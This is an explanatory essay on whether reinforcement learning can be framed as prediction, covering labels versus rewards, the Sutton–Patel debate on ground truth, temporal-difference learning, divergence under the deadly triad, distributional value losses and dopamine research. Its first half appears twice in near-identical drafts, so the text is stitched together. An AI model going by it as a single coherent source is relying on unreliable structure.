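# Can reinforcement learning be described as prediction?

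## Labels, rewards and two meanings of ground truth

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a reward, a number that scores how well it did. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play backgammon, chess and Go at least as well as the best human players. AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, every training input comes with a correct answer, called the label, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels.

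Supervised learning is easy to describe as prediction, because the system guesses a label and is then adjusted according to the difference between its guess and the correct label. RL fits that description less well, because the system is usually never shown the right action. But many RL systems do predict how much reward is still to come, and researchers in probability theory and neuroscience have tried to describe all of RL as some form of prediction. Whether they succeed depends on what, if anything, each part of an RL system has to match.

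### One prompt, three replies

Suppose a language model receives a prompt with three possible replies, A, B and C, and before training gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those probabilities are its policy for this prompt. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines a policy as a mapping from the situations a system perceives to the actions it takes, and allows the mapping to be probabilistic, as it is here.

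In supervised learning, the model gets labelled examples, such as this prompt with the label "B". Barto and Dietterich (2004) describe the general set-up in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*. The inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and a loss function measures how far the system's output is from the label. The goal is to minimise the expected loss over that distribution, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. For categories, the usual loss is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one; for numbers, it is the squared error.

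Language models use a different measure, log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the model gave B a probability of 0.3, so the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given B a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

The model gives each reply a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The slope of the log-loss with respect to each raw score is the probability the model gave minus the target probability, which is 1 for B, the labelled reply, and 0 for the others. The slopes are therefore 0.5 for A, −0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. A step of size 1 against the slope lowers A's raw score by 0.5, raises B's by 0.7 and lowers C's by 0.2, which changes the probabilities to roughly 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. One label has corrected the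 probabilities of all three replies, and the model did not have to try any of them.

Next-token training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, works this way. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training program feeds the model a stretch of existing text and uses the token that follows as the label. The philosopher Daniel Rothschild counts this as supervised learning in the plain sense, with labels that come automatically from raw text (Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*). Others prefer to call it "self-supervised", though the arithmetic is the same.

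In the reward case, the same model gets the same prompt and samples a reply from its policy. The reply is A, and a scorer (a person, a program or another model) gives it 0.4, which is the only feedback.

If the exchange went on for several steps, later rewards would count as well. The return is the total reward that follows from a given moment, and most work discounts the later part of it. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, writes it as

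r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a situation is the return to expect from it if the system keeps to a given policy. In the example there is one reply and one score, so the return and the reward are the same number.

### What a score leaves out

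Sutton and Barto call the label instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action whatever the learner did. They call the reward evaluative feedback, because it depends entirely on what the learner did. If the model had picked C, the label would still have been "B", but no one would have observed the reward of 0.4.

A reward of 0.4 is not enough to tell whether A is a good reply. If B would have earned 0.5 and C 0.1, then A is second best. If B and C would both have earned 0.1, then A is the right reply and the model should stick to it. Barto and Dietterich explain the difficulty by comparing two kinds of search. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on reaching the name, because the entry alone is enough to identify it. Finding the better of two options requires examining both, because being better is a relative property. Their everyday example is a person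 walking around with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading measures the signal where the person is standing but doesn't show which way to walk.

Barto makes the same point about direction. In supervised learning, the error is measured against a standard of correctness and shows the learner which way to change. Evaluative feedback may show that behaviour improved, and even by how much, but the learner still has to find out by experiment what to change. Barto summarises supervised learning as matching a standard and RL as maximising a score.

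This lowers the reward a learner earns, an effect Sutton and Barto measured on 2,000 randomly generated problems. Each problem offered ten actions with noisy rewards, and the learner had 1,000 choices. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of that action had given poor rewards, and it never tried the action again. It earned about 1 per choice, when roughly 1.55 was possible. A learner that took a random action one time in ten usually found the best action, but never chose it more than 91% of the time because it kept taking random actions. A model that learns from labels doesn't have to trade off trying other actions against taking the best one it has found.

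Barto and Dietterich consider whether RL can be described as reducing a loss. The loss of an action would be the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action taken. If A earns 0.4 and B, the best action, would have earned 0.5, the loss for A is 0.1. This definition is sound, but the learner can't use it, because computing the loss requires knowing the reward of the best action, and the learner is still trying to find out which action is best.

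A more promising route is to have the system predict the scores and then pick the reply with the highest prediction. Here the word "target" enters. A great many learning rules, as Sutton and Barto observe, share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

The target is the value that the update moves the estimate towards. If the model predicts a score of 0.6 for A and the observed score is 0.4, the target is 0.4, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.58. This is a simple case of supervised learning, with the observed score as the label.

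Predicting scores accurately and choosing the best reply are different goals. Suppose the true scores of replies A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A predictor that estimates them as 0.46, 0.45 and 0.1 is never off by more than 0.06, yet it selects A, the wrong reply. A predictor that estimates them as 4, 5 and 1 is far less accurate but correctly selects B. Barto and Dietterich base their main conclusion on this difference. Anyone can turn a supervised problem into an RL problem by treating small losses as large rewards, though the result is harder to solve than the original, but the reverse conversion is not possible in general. The goal in RL is to find the action with the highest reward, which does not always require an accurate copy of the reward function.

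They cautioned in 2004 that researchers do not fully agree on these distinctions and that newer algorithms can blur them, and that caution is still sensible.

### Byrnes, Sutton and the answer key

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the verified answer against which people check a model. The term has become awkward in discussions of RL because two researchers use it in nearly opposite ways.

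Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn the way he thinks brains do, illustrates supervised learning with a golfer's flinch (Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, last revised January 2026). Somebody shouts "Fore!", half a second later a ball hits the golfer in the face, and after enough repetitions the golfer flinches at the shout. The blow is the ground truth, because it establishes in hindsight what the prediction should have been. An RL learner finds out only that it messed up. Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician whose latest attempt at a proof has failed. The information about what to do differently next time isn't in the mathematician's brain or anywhere else. For Byrnes, a large part of what makes a problem an RL problem is that even afterwards nobody can say what the output should have been, although some outputs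 are better than others.

Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook and a Turing Award winner, took the other side in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 (Patel, in *Richard Sutton*). Sutton said that RL has ground truth and language models don't. He argued that a language model learns from records of situations and what a person did in them. When it later says something in ordinary use, it gets no feedback about the right thing to say, because nothing in the set-up defines what that is. Patel had suggested that text gives models a good prior, meaning a reasonable starting guess for later learning to build on. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and that here there is no truth to guess about. In RL, he said, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward." He said a model of the physical world also has ground truth, since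 the learner predicts what will happen and then sees what happens.

Patel objected that language models do predict what a user will say next, and that you can ask them to. Sutton agreed that they would answer, but said they would not be surprised if the user said something else, meaning that nothing in them would change. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction isn't literally predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied, in what is probably the most important line in the exchange, that the next token is what the model should say, which makes it an action and not a prediction of how the world will respond. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was the model's goal, Sutton refused to call it a goal because predicting tokens does not influence them.

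Patel's strongest example was mathematics. Models trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he argued that they must therefore have had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation and planning than to learning about an empirical world, but he accepted that a system doing mathematics can have the goal of finding a proof. This concession limits his complaint to models that have only learned to continue text, and to what happens, or fails to happen, in them after training stops.

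Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, complained that Sutton's uses of words do not match their common usage. On "ground truth" the complaint has some force, since a next-token label is about as ordinary an example of ground truth as machine learning has to offer. But Sutton is not confused. Byrnes means the correct action. Sutton means an observed outcome, something that happens in the world after the system has acted or predicted and that can prove it wrong. The two come apart in the example, and they come together again in plain forecasting:

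| Case | Does the learner receive the correct output? | Does the learner observe what happened afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the label "B" | Yes | No |
| Reply A, scored 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Next-token training | Yes, the token that the writer used | Only as text that already existed |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Yes, the weather supplies it | Yes |

In the last row, the outcome is the correct output. A forecaster who predicted a dry day and saw rain knows both what happened and what the forecast should have been. The outcome of an action doesn't show which action would have been right. When a proof fails, the mathematician in Byrnes's example still doesn't know what he should have done instead. I suspect most of the confusion comes from people assuming that outcomes reveal the right answer for actions as they do for forecasts.

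## Labels, rewards and two meanings of ground truth

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for how well it did. Training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely. Researchers have used RL to build programs that play backgammon, chess and Go at least as well as the best human players, and AI companies now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, after those models have learned to predict text. In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, every training input comes with a correct answer, called the label, and training adjusts the system until its outputs match the labels.

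Supervised learning is easy to describe as prediction. The system guesses a label, is shown the correct one, and changes to reduce the difference. RL fits that description less well, because usually nobody shows the system the right action. But RL systems do make predictions (many estimate how much reward is still to come), and researchers in probability theory and neuroscience have tried to describe all of RL as some kind of prediction. Whether they succeed depends on what, if anything, each part of an RL system has to match.

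### One prompt, three replies

Suppose a language model has three possible replies to a prompt, A, B and C, and before training it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Those probabilities are its policy for this prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) define a policy as a mapping from the situations a system perceives to the actions it takes, and they allow the mapping to be probabilistic, as it is here.

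A labelled example would pair this prompt with the label "B". *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (Barto and Dietterich, 2004) describes the general set-up for learning from such examples. The inputs come from a fixed probability distribution, and a loss function measures how far the system's output is from the label. The goal is to minimise the expected loss over that distribution, so common inputs count for more than rare ones. The usual loss for a category is 0 if the answer is correct and 1 if it is wrong, and for a number it is the squared error.

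Language models use a different measure, log-loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. If the model had given B a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

The model gives each reply a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their total. The slope of the log-loss with respect to each raw score is the probability the model gave that reply minus the probability the label assigns it, which is 0.5 for A, −0.7 for B and 0.2 for C. One full step against the slope lowers A's raw score by 0.5, raises B's by 0.7 and lowers C's by 0.2, which changes the probabilities to roughly 0.28, 0.56 and 0.15. One label has therefore corrected the model's estimates for all three replies without the model having to try any of them.

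Next-token training, the long first stage in which a language model learns from text, works this way. A token is a word or a piece of one. The training program feeds the model a stretch of existing text, and the token that comes next in that text serves as the label, so no annotator has to write one. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, a philosophical paper on what AI suggests about human learning, counts this as supervised learning in the plain sense. Others prefer to call it "self-supervised", though the arithmetic is the same.

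In the reward case, the same model gets the same prompt and picks a reply at random according to its policy. It picks A, and a scorer (a person, a program or another model) returns 0.4, which is the only feedback.

If the exchange went on for several steps, later rewards would count as well. The return is the total reward that follows from a given moment, and most work discounts the later part of it. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, writes it as

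r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives at the third step adds 0.81 to the return. The value of a situation is the return to expect from it if the system keeps to a given policy. In the example there is one reply and one score, so the return and the reward are the same number.

### What a score leaves out

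Sutton and Barto call the label instructive feedback, which indicates the correct action whatever the learner did, and the reward evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on what the learner did. If the model had picked C, the label would still have been "B", but nobody would have seen the reward of 0.4.

A reward of 0.4 for reply A does not show whether A was the best reply available. If B would have earned 0.5 and C 0.1, then A is second best. If B and C would both have earned 0.1, then A is the right reply and the model should stick to it. Barto and Dietterich explain the difficulty by comparing two kinds of search. Someone looking for "Adam Smith" in a telephone directory can stop on reaching the name, because the entry can be recognised without checking any others. To establish which of two options is better, a searcher has to examine both. Their everyday example is a person walking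 about with a mobile phone in search of a signal. Each reading rates the spot where the person stands but does not show which way to walk.

Barto likewise says that the error in supervised learning comes from a standard of correctness and shows the learner which way to change. Evaluative feedback may show that behaviour improved, and even by how much, but still leave the learner to find out by experiment what to change. He summarises the difference by saying that a supervised system tries to match a standard, while an RL system tries to maximise a score.

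This affects learning in practice, as Sutton and Barto showed on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions, noisy rewards and 1,000 choices. A greedy learner, which always took the action with the best average so far, found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its early samples of that action had been disappointing and it never went back. It earned about 1 per choice where roughly 1.55 was possible. A learner that took a random action one time in ten usually found the best action, but never chose it more than 91% of the time because it kept experimenting. A model that learns from labels doesn't have to choose between trying other actions and taking the best one it has found.

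Barto and Dietterich consider describing RL as reducing a loss, where the loss of an action is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action taken. If A earned 0.4 and B, the best action, would have earned 0.5, the loss for A is 0.1. The definition is sound, but the learner can't use it, because computing the loss requires knowing the best action, which is what the learner is trying to find.

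A more promising route is to have the system predict the scores and then pick the reply with the highest prediction. Here the word "target" enters. A great many learning rules, as Sutton and Barto observe, share one form:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (target − old estimate)

The target is the value that the update moves the estimate towards. If the model's estimate of A's score is 0.6 and the observed score is 0.4, the target is 0.4, and a step size of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.58. This is a simple case of supervised learning, with the observed score as the label.

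Predicting scores accurately and choosing the best reply are different goals. Suppose replies A, B and C have true scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. A predictor that estimates 0.46, 0.45 and 0.1 is never off by more than 0.06, but it selects A, the wrong reply. A predictor that estimates 4, 5 and 1 is off by a factor of ten on every score, yet it selects B, the right one. Barto and Dietterich use this difference to support their main conclusion, that a supervised problem can be turned into an RL problem but the reverse is not possible in general. The conversion to RL treats small losses as large rewards, and the resulting problem is harder to solve than the original. The goal in RL is to find the action with the highest reward, and a learner can do that with an inaccurate model of the reward function or fail with an accurate one.

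They cautioned in 2004 that researchers do not fully agree on these distinctions and that newer algorithms can blur them, and this caution is still sensible.

### Byrnes, Sutton and the answer key

In machine learning, "ground truth" usually means the verified answer that people check a model against. The term has become awkward in discussions of RL because two researchers use it in nearly opposite ways.

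In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 4. The short-term predictor*, an essay last revised in January 2026, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes illustrates supervised learning with a golfer's flinch. Somebody shouts "Fore!", and half a second later a ball hits the golfer in the face. After enough repetitions, the golfer flinches at the shout. The blow is the ground truth because it shows in hindsight what the prediction should have been. An RL learner, by contrast, learns only that it made a mistake. Byrnes gives the example of a mathematician whose latest attempt at a proof has failed. The information about what to do differently next time isn't in the mathematician's brain or anywhere else. Byrnes considers this a large part of what makes a problem an RL problem. Some outputs are better than others, but even afterwards nobody can say what the output should have been.

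Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook and a Turing Award winner, argued the opposite in September 2025, in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard Sutton*. He said that RL has a ground truth and language models don't. Roughly, he reasoned that a language model learns from records of situations and what some person did in them. When it later produces text in ordinary use, it gets no feedback about the right thing to say, because nothing in the set-up defines what that is. Patel had suggested that text gives models a good prior, a reasonable starting guess for later learning to build on. Sutton answered that a prior has to be a guess about some truth, and that there is no such truth here. In RL, he said, "the right thing to do is the thing that gets you reward." A model of the physical world can also be checked, since the learner predicts what will happen and then sees what happens.

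Patel objected that language models do predict what a user will say next, and that one can ask them for the prediction. Sutton agreed that they would answer, but said they would not be surprised if the user said something else, meaning that nothing in them would change as a result. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction isn't literally predicting what comes next and updating on the surprise. Sutton replied that the next token is an action, what the model should say, and not a prediction of what the world will do in response. Patel suggested that next-token prediction is the model's goal, but Sutton disagreed because predicting tokens does not influence them.

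Patel's strongest argument came from mathematics. Models trained with RL had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, so he argued that they must have had the goal of getting problems right. Sutton replied that mathematics is closer to computation and planning than to learning about an empirical world, but he accepted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. This concession limits his complaint to models that have only learned to continue text, and to what fails to happen in them after training stops.

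Mowshowitz (2025), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reading of the interview, complained that Sutton was using words in ways that few other people do. On "ground truth" the complaint has some force, since a next-token label is about as ordinary an example of ground truth as machine learning has to offer. Still, Sutton's usage is coherent. Byrnes means the correct action. Sutton means an observed outcome, something that happens in the world after the system has acted or predicted and that can prove it wrong. The two come apart in the example with three replies, and they coincide in plain forecasting:

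| Case | Does the learner receive the correct output? | Does the learner observe what happened afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the label "B" | Yes | No |
| Reply A, scored 0.4 | No | Yes |
| Next-token training | Yes, the token that the writer used | Only as text that already existed |
| Forecasting tomorrow's rain | Yes, the weather supplies it | Yes |

A forecaster who predicts a dry day and then sees rain knows both what happened and what the forecast should have been. With actions, seeing the outcome doesn't reveal the right answer. A mathematician whose proof fails has observed an outcome but is no wiser about what to try next. Much of the confusion probably comes from assuming that actions are like forecasts in this respect. Byrnes himself uses "ground truth" in both senses. In the passage that contrasts the two kinds of learning, he calls "you messed up" a ground-truth signal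 too, though a much less helpful one.

The two positions are compatible. Sutton's definition establishes what "right" means, but it doesn't identify the right action. If B would earn 0.5, then B is the right reply by that definition, but a learner cannot identify it from A's 0.4 alone. The learner could do so by trying all three replies often enough, so Byrnes's claim is too strong for tiny problems. The claim holds for realistic problems because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ replies a hundred tokens long, which is far too many to try.

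Sutton's worry about labels also applies to the example. The label "B" records what some person wrote. If that person was wrong, and the scorer would give B only 0.1, then a model that matches the label perfectly scores 0.1, and nothing in next-token training would reveal the problem. Patel is right that during training, the token is a forecast of what a writer wrote, which the text confirms or refutes. But when the model is in use, the token is an action, and there is no text to check it against.

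About a week later, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel conceded the point about terminology, that a record of what a human was likely to say is not ground truth in Sutton's sense. He cared about whether imitation helps models learn from ground truth later, and he thought it obviously does. RL had produced olympiad medals and working software, and he believed nobody could have achieved this by RL from scratch. He offered no experiment to support that belief, and his own example from Go counts slightly against it, because AlphaZero, which used no human games, was stronger than AlphaGo, which started from them. But every game of Go has a winner, so even random play earns some reward. If every proof that an untrained model writes scores 0, the scores don't show which proofs are better, so the model can't start learning from them.

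Patel also repeated a claim from the interview, that imitation is just RL with a short horizon: the episode is one token long, and the reward is proportional to how well the model predicted the true token. Formally, this is the one-way conversion that Barto and Dietterich allow, but episode length doesn't distinguish imitation from RL. Reply A with its 0.4 is also a single-action episode, and the feedback is still evaluative. The difference is that log-loss uses the identity of the true token. A learner that guessed A and was told only "wrong" would still have to choose between B and C. Barto was worried about this confusion in 1995. A supervised network also produces an output, receives an error and adjusts, which looks a lot like trial and error, so he preferred to call RL "generate-and-test".

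### What labels are for

Rothschild tries to close the gap between reinforcement learning and prediction by broadening what counts as a label. He argues that labels matter because they let the training procedure evaluate the system and so guide improvement, and that who or what produced them is secondary. On this view, labels fall on a spectrum. At one end, a person writes "cat" under a picture. Next-token training takes its labels from the text itself. Diffusion image generators learn from pictures to which the training program has added random noise, and the noise is the label. Further along are game-playing systems that learn to predict how promising a position is, with targets that come partly from their own later estimates.

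Rothschild recognizes that the claim could be empty, since almost any learning problem can be given some evaluative signal. He thinks the discovery is that so many problems can be recast in a form that current networks can solve. Some still can't be. He says, for example, that deep networks do not recover Newton's laws from observations of systems that obey them. Sutton had told Patel that supervised learning does not happen in nature and that squirrels don't go to school. Rothschild accepts this for ready-made labels but suggests that animals may construct supervised subproblems from their own experience.

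This narrows the gap, but by less than it first appears, because part of the narrowing comes from wording. Rothschild's abstract describes supervised learning as driven by evaluative feedback, which is Sutton and Barto's term for the feedback in reinforcement learning. And on his own account, a label allows the training procedure both to evaluate a guess and to correct it, whereas the 0.4 only allows it to evaluate A. Rothschild does make it plausible that an RL system can contain supervised learning as a component, most obviously in predicting scores, and that this component can account for much of the system's learning. But he does not claim that choosing actions is itself supervised learning, and he writes that learning from consequences is about "the control of behavior, not merely prediction".

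### Three questions for each part

If an RL system can have supervised parts, there is little use in asking whether RL as a whole has ground truth. The parts need separate treatment, and three questions are enough to tell them apart:

1. What does training compare the output with?
2. Does the learner get to see that thing?
3. Does that thing depend on the learner?

In the labelled example, training compares the learner's output with "B", which the learner sees. "B" is a fixed target, meaning that it doesn't depend on the learner's estimates or behaviour. For the estimate of A's score, training compares the estimate with 0.4, which the learner also sees, but this target depends on the learner in part. The scorer would have given A the same mark whoever wrote it, but the learner's choice of A determined that it saw A's mark and not the marks for B and C. The choice of A over B and C would naturally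 be compared with the best reply, but the learner never sees which reply is best.

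## Value learning: predicting reward when the target moves

Reply A earned its score immediately. In most RL problems the reward comes many actions later, so the system has to predict the value of the situation it is in. Researchers call the situation a state, and write its value as

v(s) = E[G | the system starts in s and follows its policy]

where G is the return and E means the average over everything that might happen next. This is a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the world later supplies a number to check it against. Sutton and Barto call the task of estimating v for a given policy "the prediction problem", and they call the task of finding a good policy "control".

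### Learning before the outcome is known

The simplest way to learn values is the Monte Carlo method. The system plays an episode to its end, adds up the discounted rewards that followed each state, and uses each total as the target for that state's estimate. This is supervised learning with a noisy label, since two visits to the same state can produce different totals.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. It relies on the fact that the return from now equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next state. Averaging both sides gives

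v(s) = E[reward + γ × v(next state)]

The learner doesn't know the true value of the next state, but it has an estimate, V, and it uses that instead. Suppose V(s) is 0.5, the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. One update goes like this:

1. The system acts in s, receives a reward of 0 and arrives in a new state s′, where V(s′) is 0.8.
2. The target for V(s) is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.
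3. The TD error is the target minus the old estimate, 0.72 − 0.5 = 0.22.
4. The new V(s) is 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.522.

Sutton and Barto compare Monte Carlo and TD learning on a drive home from work. The driver leaves the highway expecting to be home in 15 minutes. Ten minutes later, the driver is stuck behind a truck and expects to need ten more. The drive from the exit actually takes 23 minutes. The Monte Carlo error for the estimate at the exit is therefore 8 minutes, and the driver can compute it only on arriving home. The TD error is 5 minutes (ten spent plus ten expected, minus 15), and the driver can compute it while still behind the truck. The other 3 minutes appear at the next step, as the error in the estimate made behind the truck. The TD errors from the exit onward add up to the Monte Carlo error, provided the estimate for each point on the route stays fixed during the trip.

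TD learning can also give better answers than Monte Carlo learning from the same data. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a learner has seen eight episodes. One began in state A, moved to state B without reward and ended with nothing. The other seven began in B, and six of them ended with a reward of 1. B led to a reward six times out of eight, so its estimated value is 0.75. Monte Carlo learning estimates A's value as 0, which fits the data exactly because the only return that ever followed A was 0. TD learning, run repeatedly over the same eight episodes, gives A a value of 0.75, because A led to B and B's value is 0.75. If what happens after B doesn't depend on how the system got there, 0.75 is the better forecast for A, even though it is far from the only return observed after A.

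Sutton and Barto tested TD and Monte Carlo learning on a random walk over five states and found that TD was consistently more accurate at the step sizes they tried. They add that nobody has proved that either method is faster in general.

### Two ways for the target to move

The target of 0.72 depends on the learner's own estimate, V(s′). Learning from one's own estimates of later states is called bootstrapping, which Sutton and Barto describe as learning "a guess from a guess". Suppose the learner then has some bad luck after s′ and lowers V(s′) to 0.6. The target for s drops to 0.54, although nothing new has happened in s. The estimate of 0.522 was 0.198 below the old target but is only 0.018 below the new one.

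The true value can also move, because it depends on the policy. Suppose that in some state, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. Under a policy that goes left half the time, the state's value is 0.5. If the learner improves and goes left nine times in ten, the value rises to 0.9. An estimate of 0.5 that was correct before the improvement is now too low by 0.4, even though the learner made no mistake about the rewards.

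These two movements have different consequences for whether value learning counts as prediction. While the policy stays fixed, each state has a true value for the learner to estimate, even though the bootstrapped targets move during learning. With a table that has one entry per state, TD estimates provably converge to these true values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, and converge on average if the step size is small and constant. When the policy changes, the true values change too, and the learner has to track them.

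Q-learning, a widely used variant, avoids the second movement. It estimates the value of each action in each state, and its target is

reward + γ × (the highest estimate among the next state's actions)

whichever action the learner takes next. The estimates therefore approach the values of the best possible policy, which the environment determines. In the left-or-right state, they approach 1 and 0 however often the learner goes right. Q-learning still bootstraps, so its targets keep moving during training, and its guarantee holds only if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The policy thus still determines which estimates improve, but no longer what they should be.

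### Half a gradient

A table stores each estimate separately, so changing V(s) doesn't change V(s′). A neural network computes every estimate from the same weights, so updating one estimate usually changes the others, including the V(s′) used in the target.

In supervised learning with a squared error, training follows the gradient, the direction in which changing the weights reduces the error fastest. The label is constant, so only the network's output can change. In TD learning the target also depends on the weights, so following the full gradient would both raise V(s) towards the target and lower the target towards V(s). With the numbers above and separate entries for the two states, one step would raise V(s) from 0.5 to 0.522 and lower V(s′) from 0.8 to about 0.78. But nothing has happened in s′ yet to suggest that 0.8 was too high. Lowering it would only move the later estimate towards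 the earlier one, which was made with less information.

Standard TD learning treats the target as a fixed label. It follows only the part of the gradient that comes from V(s) and leaves out the part that comes from the target, which is why researchers call the update a semi-gradient. As a result, the usual guarantee for gradient methods, that small enough steps reduce the error, no longer applies.

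Even with a single weight w, updates can move a network's estimates away from the true values. Suppose the network's estimate is w for one state and 2w for the next, and there are no rewards, so both true values are 0. With w at 1 and γ at 0.9, the target for the first state is 1.8 and the error is 0.8. A step size of 0.1 raises w to 1.08, but this also raises the target to 1.944, so the error grows to 0.864. If the learner keeps updating the first state, w grows by 8% each time, without limit.

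This learner never updates the second state, but estimates can diverge even when a learner updates every state equally often. The computer scientist Leemon Baird published an example in 1995 with seven states, no rewards, and a policy that always moves to the seventh state. The estimate for each of the first six states is twice that state's own weight plus a weight shared by all seven. The seventh state's estimate is its own weight plus twice the shared weight. Setting all the weights to 0 would give exactly the right values.

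In a common version, γ is 0.99 and every weight starts at 1 except the seventh state's own weight, which starts at 10. The first six estimates are then each 3 and the seventh is 12, so the target for the first six is 11.88, which is 8.88 above their estimates. One round of updates to all seven states with a step size of 0.01 raises the first six estimates to 3.89. It also raises the shared weight, which counts double in the seventh state, so the seventh estimate rises to 13.06 and the gap between the target and the first six estimates widens to 9.04. Further rounds widen the gap without limit.

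The policy in this example would reach the seventh state and stay there. A learner that updated states as often as the policy visits them would therefore mostly update the seventh, which pulls its estimate down. This failure requires estimates that share weights, bootstrapping, and updates spread over states in different proportions from the policy's visits. Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad". An ordinary supervised learner can't fail in this way, because its labels don't rise when its outputs do.

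The usual precaution is a target network. Deep Q-networks, which combine Q-learning with neural networks, compute the targets from a second copy of the network that changes more slowly than the one in training. If the copy still gives V(s′) as 0.8 while the live network has moved to 0.6, the target for s stays at 0.72 until the copy changes. When engineers refresh the copy only occasionally, training becomes a series of short supervised problems, each with fixed labels. This steadies learning but doesn't make the labels correct. In the one-weight case, a frozen copy holds the target at 1.8, the live weight rises to 1.8, and the next refresh sets the target to 3.24.

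### Borrowing the loss from supervised learning

Value networks trained this way had also proved hard to enlarge, while supervised networks kept improving with size. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) asked whether squared error was part of the cause. They divided the range of possible values into bins, had the network output a probability for each bin, and used the average as the value estimate. They also turned the target into a distribution over the same bins. For example, with bins at 0.7 and 0.8, a target of 0.72 can be written as 80% on the first and 20% on the second. HL-Gauss, the version that worked best, spreads the target over about six neighbouring bins in a bell curve. Training then minimises cross-entropy, which is log-loss averaged over the target's probabilities and is the same kind of loss used to train language models on text.

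HL-Gauss improved results over squared error by about 30% on single Atari games with one type of large network, by a factor of 1.8 to 2.1 when one network learned many Atari games, by 67% on robotic manipulation, by 40% on the word game Wordle and by 70% in chess. The percentages measure different things. The chess figure, for example, is the reduction in the gap between the network and Stockfish, the engine that served as its teacher. The researchers concluded from diagnostic experiments that the new loss handles noisy targets better and lets a network use more of its capacity to follow moving ones.

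A 2017 method called C51 already predicted a distribution over returns with a similar loss, and *Stop Regressing* mainly showed how much the change of loss helps large networks. The target probabilities still come from a reward plus an estimate from a slow-moving copy of the network. In language-model training, some developers have since avoided the moving target by not using a value network. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each reply's score with the average score of other replies to the same prompt.

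### The dopamine evidence

TD learning began partly as a model of animal behaviour, and its best-known scientific success is in neuroscience. Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine into regions involved in motivation and action. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared the TD error with recordings from these neurons in monkeys.

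In one task, a monkey got a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired below their normal rate when the juice would have come. Between 55% and 80% of the dopamine neurons responded in these ways.

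The TD error reproduces the pattern. If the juice is a reward of 1 and there is no discounting, the juice produces an error of 1 before training, because all estimates are 0. After training, the unexpected light raises the estimate from 0 to 1, producing an error of 1 at the light. The juice then matches the estimate, so the error is 0. If the juice doesn't come, the error is −1.

The match was impressive, but it depended on assuming a record of how long ago the light appeared, which the model needs to time the dip correctly. Schultz and colleagues gave the model a separate signal, with its own weight, for each moment after the light, and they acknowledged that virtually nothing was known about how brains keep such a record.

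Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, challenged the theory with eleven tests in mice. They measured dopamine in the core of the nucleus accumbens, which they chose because the evidence for reward prediction error was strongest there. They proposed instead that when a reward arrives, the animal looks back in memory for whatever preceded it more often than chance, and only afterwards converts this into a prediction. On this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

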